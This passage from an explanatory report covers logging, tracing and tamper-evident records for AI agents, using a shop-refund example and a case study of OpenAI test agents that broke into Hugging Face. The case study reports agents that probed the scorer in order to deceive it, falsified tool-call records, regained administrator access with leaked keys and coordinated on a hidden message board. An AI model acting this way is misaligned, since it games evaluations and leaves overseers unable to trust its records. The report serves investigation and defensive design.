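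| Who overrode what? | The person's account, the request as it appeared on the screen, the decision and the time |
| What happened outside? | The tool's arguments, its result and the payment company's reference number |

The log needs separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because a provider may pass a flagged request to a weaker model. It also needs version numbers because settings change, and an investigator can learn little from a score of 0.7 without knowing that day's threshold. The shop can keep one copy of each version of its rules and instructions and put only the version number in each record.

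### One refund as a trace

Suppose a customer returns a €150 kettle and the agent proposes a full refund. The shop's gate holds refunds above €100 until an employee approves them, so the trace looks like this:

| Span | Parent | Event | Stored with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | The customer's message starts the agent | Account, conversation, agent version, instruction version |
| 2 | 1 | A filter checks the message | Score 0.03, threshold 0.80, passed |
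| 3 | 1 | The model asks for the order record | Model version, tool, order number |
| 4 | 3 | The database returns the record | Price €150, delivered 12 days ago |
| 5 | 1 | The model asks for the refund | Model version, amount €150 |
| 6 | 5 | The gate checks the request and holds it | Rule version, every verdict, reason for the hold |
| 7 | 6 | An employee releases the hold | Employee's account, what the screen showed |
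| 8 | 6 | The gate pays | Credential, payment number, result |

A span is the record of one operation, with a start time and an end time. All eight spans carry the same trace identifier. Each also has its own span identifier and that of its parent, the operation that led to it, so an investigator who starts from the payment can follow the parents back to the customer's message. If the times show that the employee released the hold two seconds after it appeared, she probably didn't read it.

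Real identifiers are long random numbers, so programs can generate them independently and almost never produce the same one twice. In the common web format, a trace identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits and a span identifier has 16. Each program passes the identifiers on when it calls the next. If the gate fails to do this, the trace splits in two, and someone has to match the halves by time and amount.

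Companies that use traces to find slow software often keep only a sample of them. If the shop kept one trace in a hundred, it would have a 55% chance of keeping no trace of any of the sixty mistaken refunds. It should keep every trace that contains a payment and sample the rest.

### A common vocabulary that isn't finished

Programs that share identifiers can still record the same event under different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use for traces, is developing common names for generative AI. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one span represents one call to a model, and the model either produces a response or requests a tool. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds names for operations such as starting an agent and running a tool. It also has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation,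 the model requested and the model that responded.

These fields cover the first question in the shop's table well and some of the others poorly. The April 2026 version has no field for an agent's permissions or an employee's approval, so the shop would have to add its own. Recording the text of messages and the standing instructions is optional and off by default. This protects customers' privacy, but it may leave an investigator with a complete trace that contains none of what people wrote.

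The names are also still changing. In June 2026, the project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice of the move. Wang's (2026) *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* reports that the new repository marked the conventions as in development and had no official release by 21 August. Greptime (2026) lists the changes in five successive versions, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software not to switch to newer names by default, so one company's logs can contain both old and new names, and a search for only one would miss part of the evidence. The shop can still use the conventions, but it should store the version number with each record.

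### Identifiers across sessions and companies

A trace usually ends when the agent has answered. If the customer writes again the next day, that message starts a new trace with a new identifier, and only the conversation or account number connects the two traces. Providers need these numbers to notice harm that someone has spread over several sessions.

Operators should give each agent its own identifier. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. Investigators can't tell such agents apart from a log that records only the credential. The agents chose names for themselves on the message board they had set up there, which helped investigators follow them but also caused confusion. Two agents used versions of the name "PHASEONE", which METR at first took for a project stage. METR learned only on its third visit to OpenAI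 that it was part of an agent's name.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through traces the agents had left behind, not through an agent identifier. They made the connection four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also come across the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

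An operator could make an agent's traffic easier to trace by having its gateway attach a signed identifier to everything the agent sends. Recipients can check the signature against a key the operator has published, whereas anyone can copy an unsigned identifier. Traffic that bypasses the gateway won't have the identifier, so investigators will still need network names and credentials to trace it.

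A permanent identifier for a customer would let companies track that person across services. A shop can avoid this by giving each company a different code for the same customer and keeping the list that links the codes.

### Making later changes visible

Anyone who can edit the shop's log could turn a €400 refund into a €40 one. A hash chain makes such a change visible. A hash function, H, turns any data into a number of fixed length, and changing a single character gives a completely different number. Each record e_i receives a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

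h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

If someone alters record 500, its hash and every later hash no longer match. A forger with full control of the log could recalculate them all, though. The shop should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. If it does so every hour, a forger can rewrite only the records added since the last hash was sent without being detected. The auditor can also use its copy to detect the deletion of the newest records, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

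Checking one old record against a hash chain can mean recalculating hundreds of thousands of hashes. A hash tree is quicker. Software hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight records, an auditor needs three hashes to verify that record 3 belongs to the log: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. She hashes record 3, combines the result with these three hashes, and compares the final hash with the root she received earlier.

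The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million records needs a proof of about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 640 bytes. The shop doesn't have to show the auditor any other customer's record.

Both methods protect a record only after it enters the log. If the log omits a payment, the chain still has no gap. If it records a €400 refund as €40, the chain preserves the wrong amount. To find these errors, the shop has to compare its log with an independent one, such as the payment company's.

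### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The program that carries out an action should write the record, since an agent's own account of a refund may be wrong. At the shop, that program is the gate, which can be allowed to add records but not to change or delete them. The agent should have no access to the log. Records should also be sent off the machine as events happen, because anyone who takes over or restarts the machine can destroy whatever is still there.

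Read access is also risky. On 19 July, agents based on another OpenAI model found signing keys that the earlier activity had left in a readable part of the package service and used them to regain administrator access. A log of tool calls can easily end up containing passwords and keys, so the shop's software should remove them before storing anything.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

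METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total working at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, whose roughly 1.2 million entries they reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

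The two sources were far more useful together because the investigators could trace a message to the agent that wrote it, read why the agent wrote it, and see what the recipients did next. To check for gaps in the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

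OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can't show how many agents saw the board but stayed out of the attack. METR later received a larger set, which came from a search for agents that had used the board, whether or not they attacked anyone, and substantially revised its report.

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, conducted its own investigation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. AI agents analysed the log in hours instead of the usual days, producing a timeline, listing the credentials involved and separating real damage from decoys. The company could later also establish the extent of the damage. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed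 was five datasets. But Hugging Face could not name the model behind the attack in its disclosure of 16 July. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning on its own servers but did not yet know that it needed to examine it.

Several things were missing from the records that METR received:

- **Times.** The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for single actions. METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
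- **Some activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased recent history. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- **Messages elsewhere.** Agents also exchanged files through outside services and other parts of the package service.
- **Certainty that nobody had altered the board.** Agents had administrator access to the machines that ran it by 19 July, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

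The public has seen even less. OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), though METR summarises it: the agents were to use one specified vulnerability and would fail if they solved the task another way. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered, agreed with METR on the questions it would answer, and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

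### False entries and unreliable analysts

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so those transcripts misrepresented what had happened. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it acknowledges that it may have missed better forgeries. In a report published the same day as METR's, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile, unless the graders and monitors used a different record from the transcripts METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it wrote its own.

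A hash chain would not have helped here, because the entries were already false when they were written. A
second record made by the machines that ran the commands, and kept out of the agents' reach, might have revealed the false entries.

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and one of five million would take a person about 250 hours to read. METR therefore left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

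GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them. Having another company's model repeat part of the work would be a sensible check.

Safety filters hindered both investigations. METR's requests triggered OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers until OpenAI switched the classifiers off. Hugging Face first tried hosted models, but they blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Anyone who may have to investigate an attack should have such a model ready beforehand.

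### Does written reasoning show why an agent acted?

METR concluded, largely from what the agents wrote while reasoning, that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Most people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test.

This reasoning is worth taking seriously because the agents wrote openly about cheating and falsifying records, and seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their thoughts. Their behaviour is also consistent with it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved, which supports the view that apparently impossible tasks led the agents to cheat.

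Yet OpenAI, which had access to the same reasoning, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hundreds of agents may have had different motives, and investigators who select different passages can produce different accounts.

A model can also leave out what influenced it. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only about a quarter of the hints that had changed its answers. GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning suggests that newer models may give investigators less to read. Some causes never appear in the reasoning because the model has no way of knowing them. An agent's notes from July, for example, could not have revealed that OpenAI's models had been rewarded for probing their surroundings and did so more often as training went on. OpenAI found this by examining earlier training runs.

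Written reasoning is therefore best treated as a claim to check against other evidence. For example, the shop's agent might write that it approved a refund because the kettle had arrived twelve days earlier. If the order record in the trace shows 45 days, the agent misread it, and if the trace contains no order record, the agent made the date up.

A stronger test is to run the case again with one thing changed. If the agent pays a wrong refund in 90 of 100 runs with a certain order note and in 5 of 100 without it, the note was a cause, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. But the test requires the same model version. METR couldn't test the main model from the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a reasonable precaution, though keeping a closely guarded copy for investigators would have allowed stronger conclusions.

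### How long to keep records, and who reads them

Investigators often need older records than they expect. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July. The first message an agent left for other agents dates from 12 May, 69 days earlier, and agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost the records of both events by the time it discovered that role.

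But the shop's conversations contain names, addresses and complaints, and deleting them leaves less for a thief to steal. The shop could delete the text of ordinary conversations after 30 days, keep identifiers and filter verdicts for a year, and keep flagged conversations until someone has dealt with them.

Under terms that applied in 2025, OpenAI kept content from business customers' programs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. Anthropic could keep conversations that its classifiers had flagged for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. These periods change, so customers should check them before relying on a provider's records.

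Both companies also let some business customers arrange zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and responses after answering. Filters can still check the text as it passes through, but the provider can't go back to it later when a new kind of attack comes to light or two harmless-looking requests turn out to belong together. This is why Anthropic normally requires data retention from members of its access programme for security work. If the kettle shop chose zero retention, its own log would be the only complete one.

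Software can also look for patterns without showing conversations to staff. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations without personal details and sort the summaries into groups. Employees see only groups above a minimum size. This works well for detecting tricks that many people are trying, but it may miss a single attacker. Under EU law, automated analysis of personal data still counts as processing, so a company needs a legal basis for it even if no employee reads the conversations.

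A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force until September. The order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI wasn't storing their data.

### Logging duties in the EU

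The EU AI Act's logging rules cover the same high-risk systems as its stop-button rule and take effect on the same postponed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 12 requires developers to build these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial changes and monitor how the system works. Developers (Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (Article 26) must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular on data protection, provides otherwise. A six-month period would have covered the events at OpenAI from April to July.

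Each party only has to keep the logs it controls. A company that uses hosted software to rank job applicants may control very little of the trace, so its contract should specify who keeps which part.

The Act specifies in detail what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 lists no fields and doesn't require protection against tampering. Handling kettle refunds isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the shop would have no duty under these articles. The Act also generally exempts testing before a system's release, so it wouldn't have required logs of OpenAI's July tests even if they had taken place in Europe.

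The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which could fill in some of the detail. It was still a draft in 2025.
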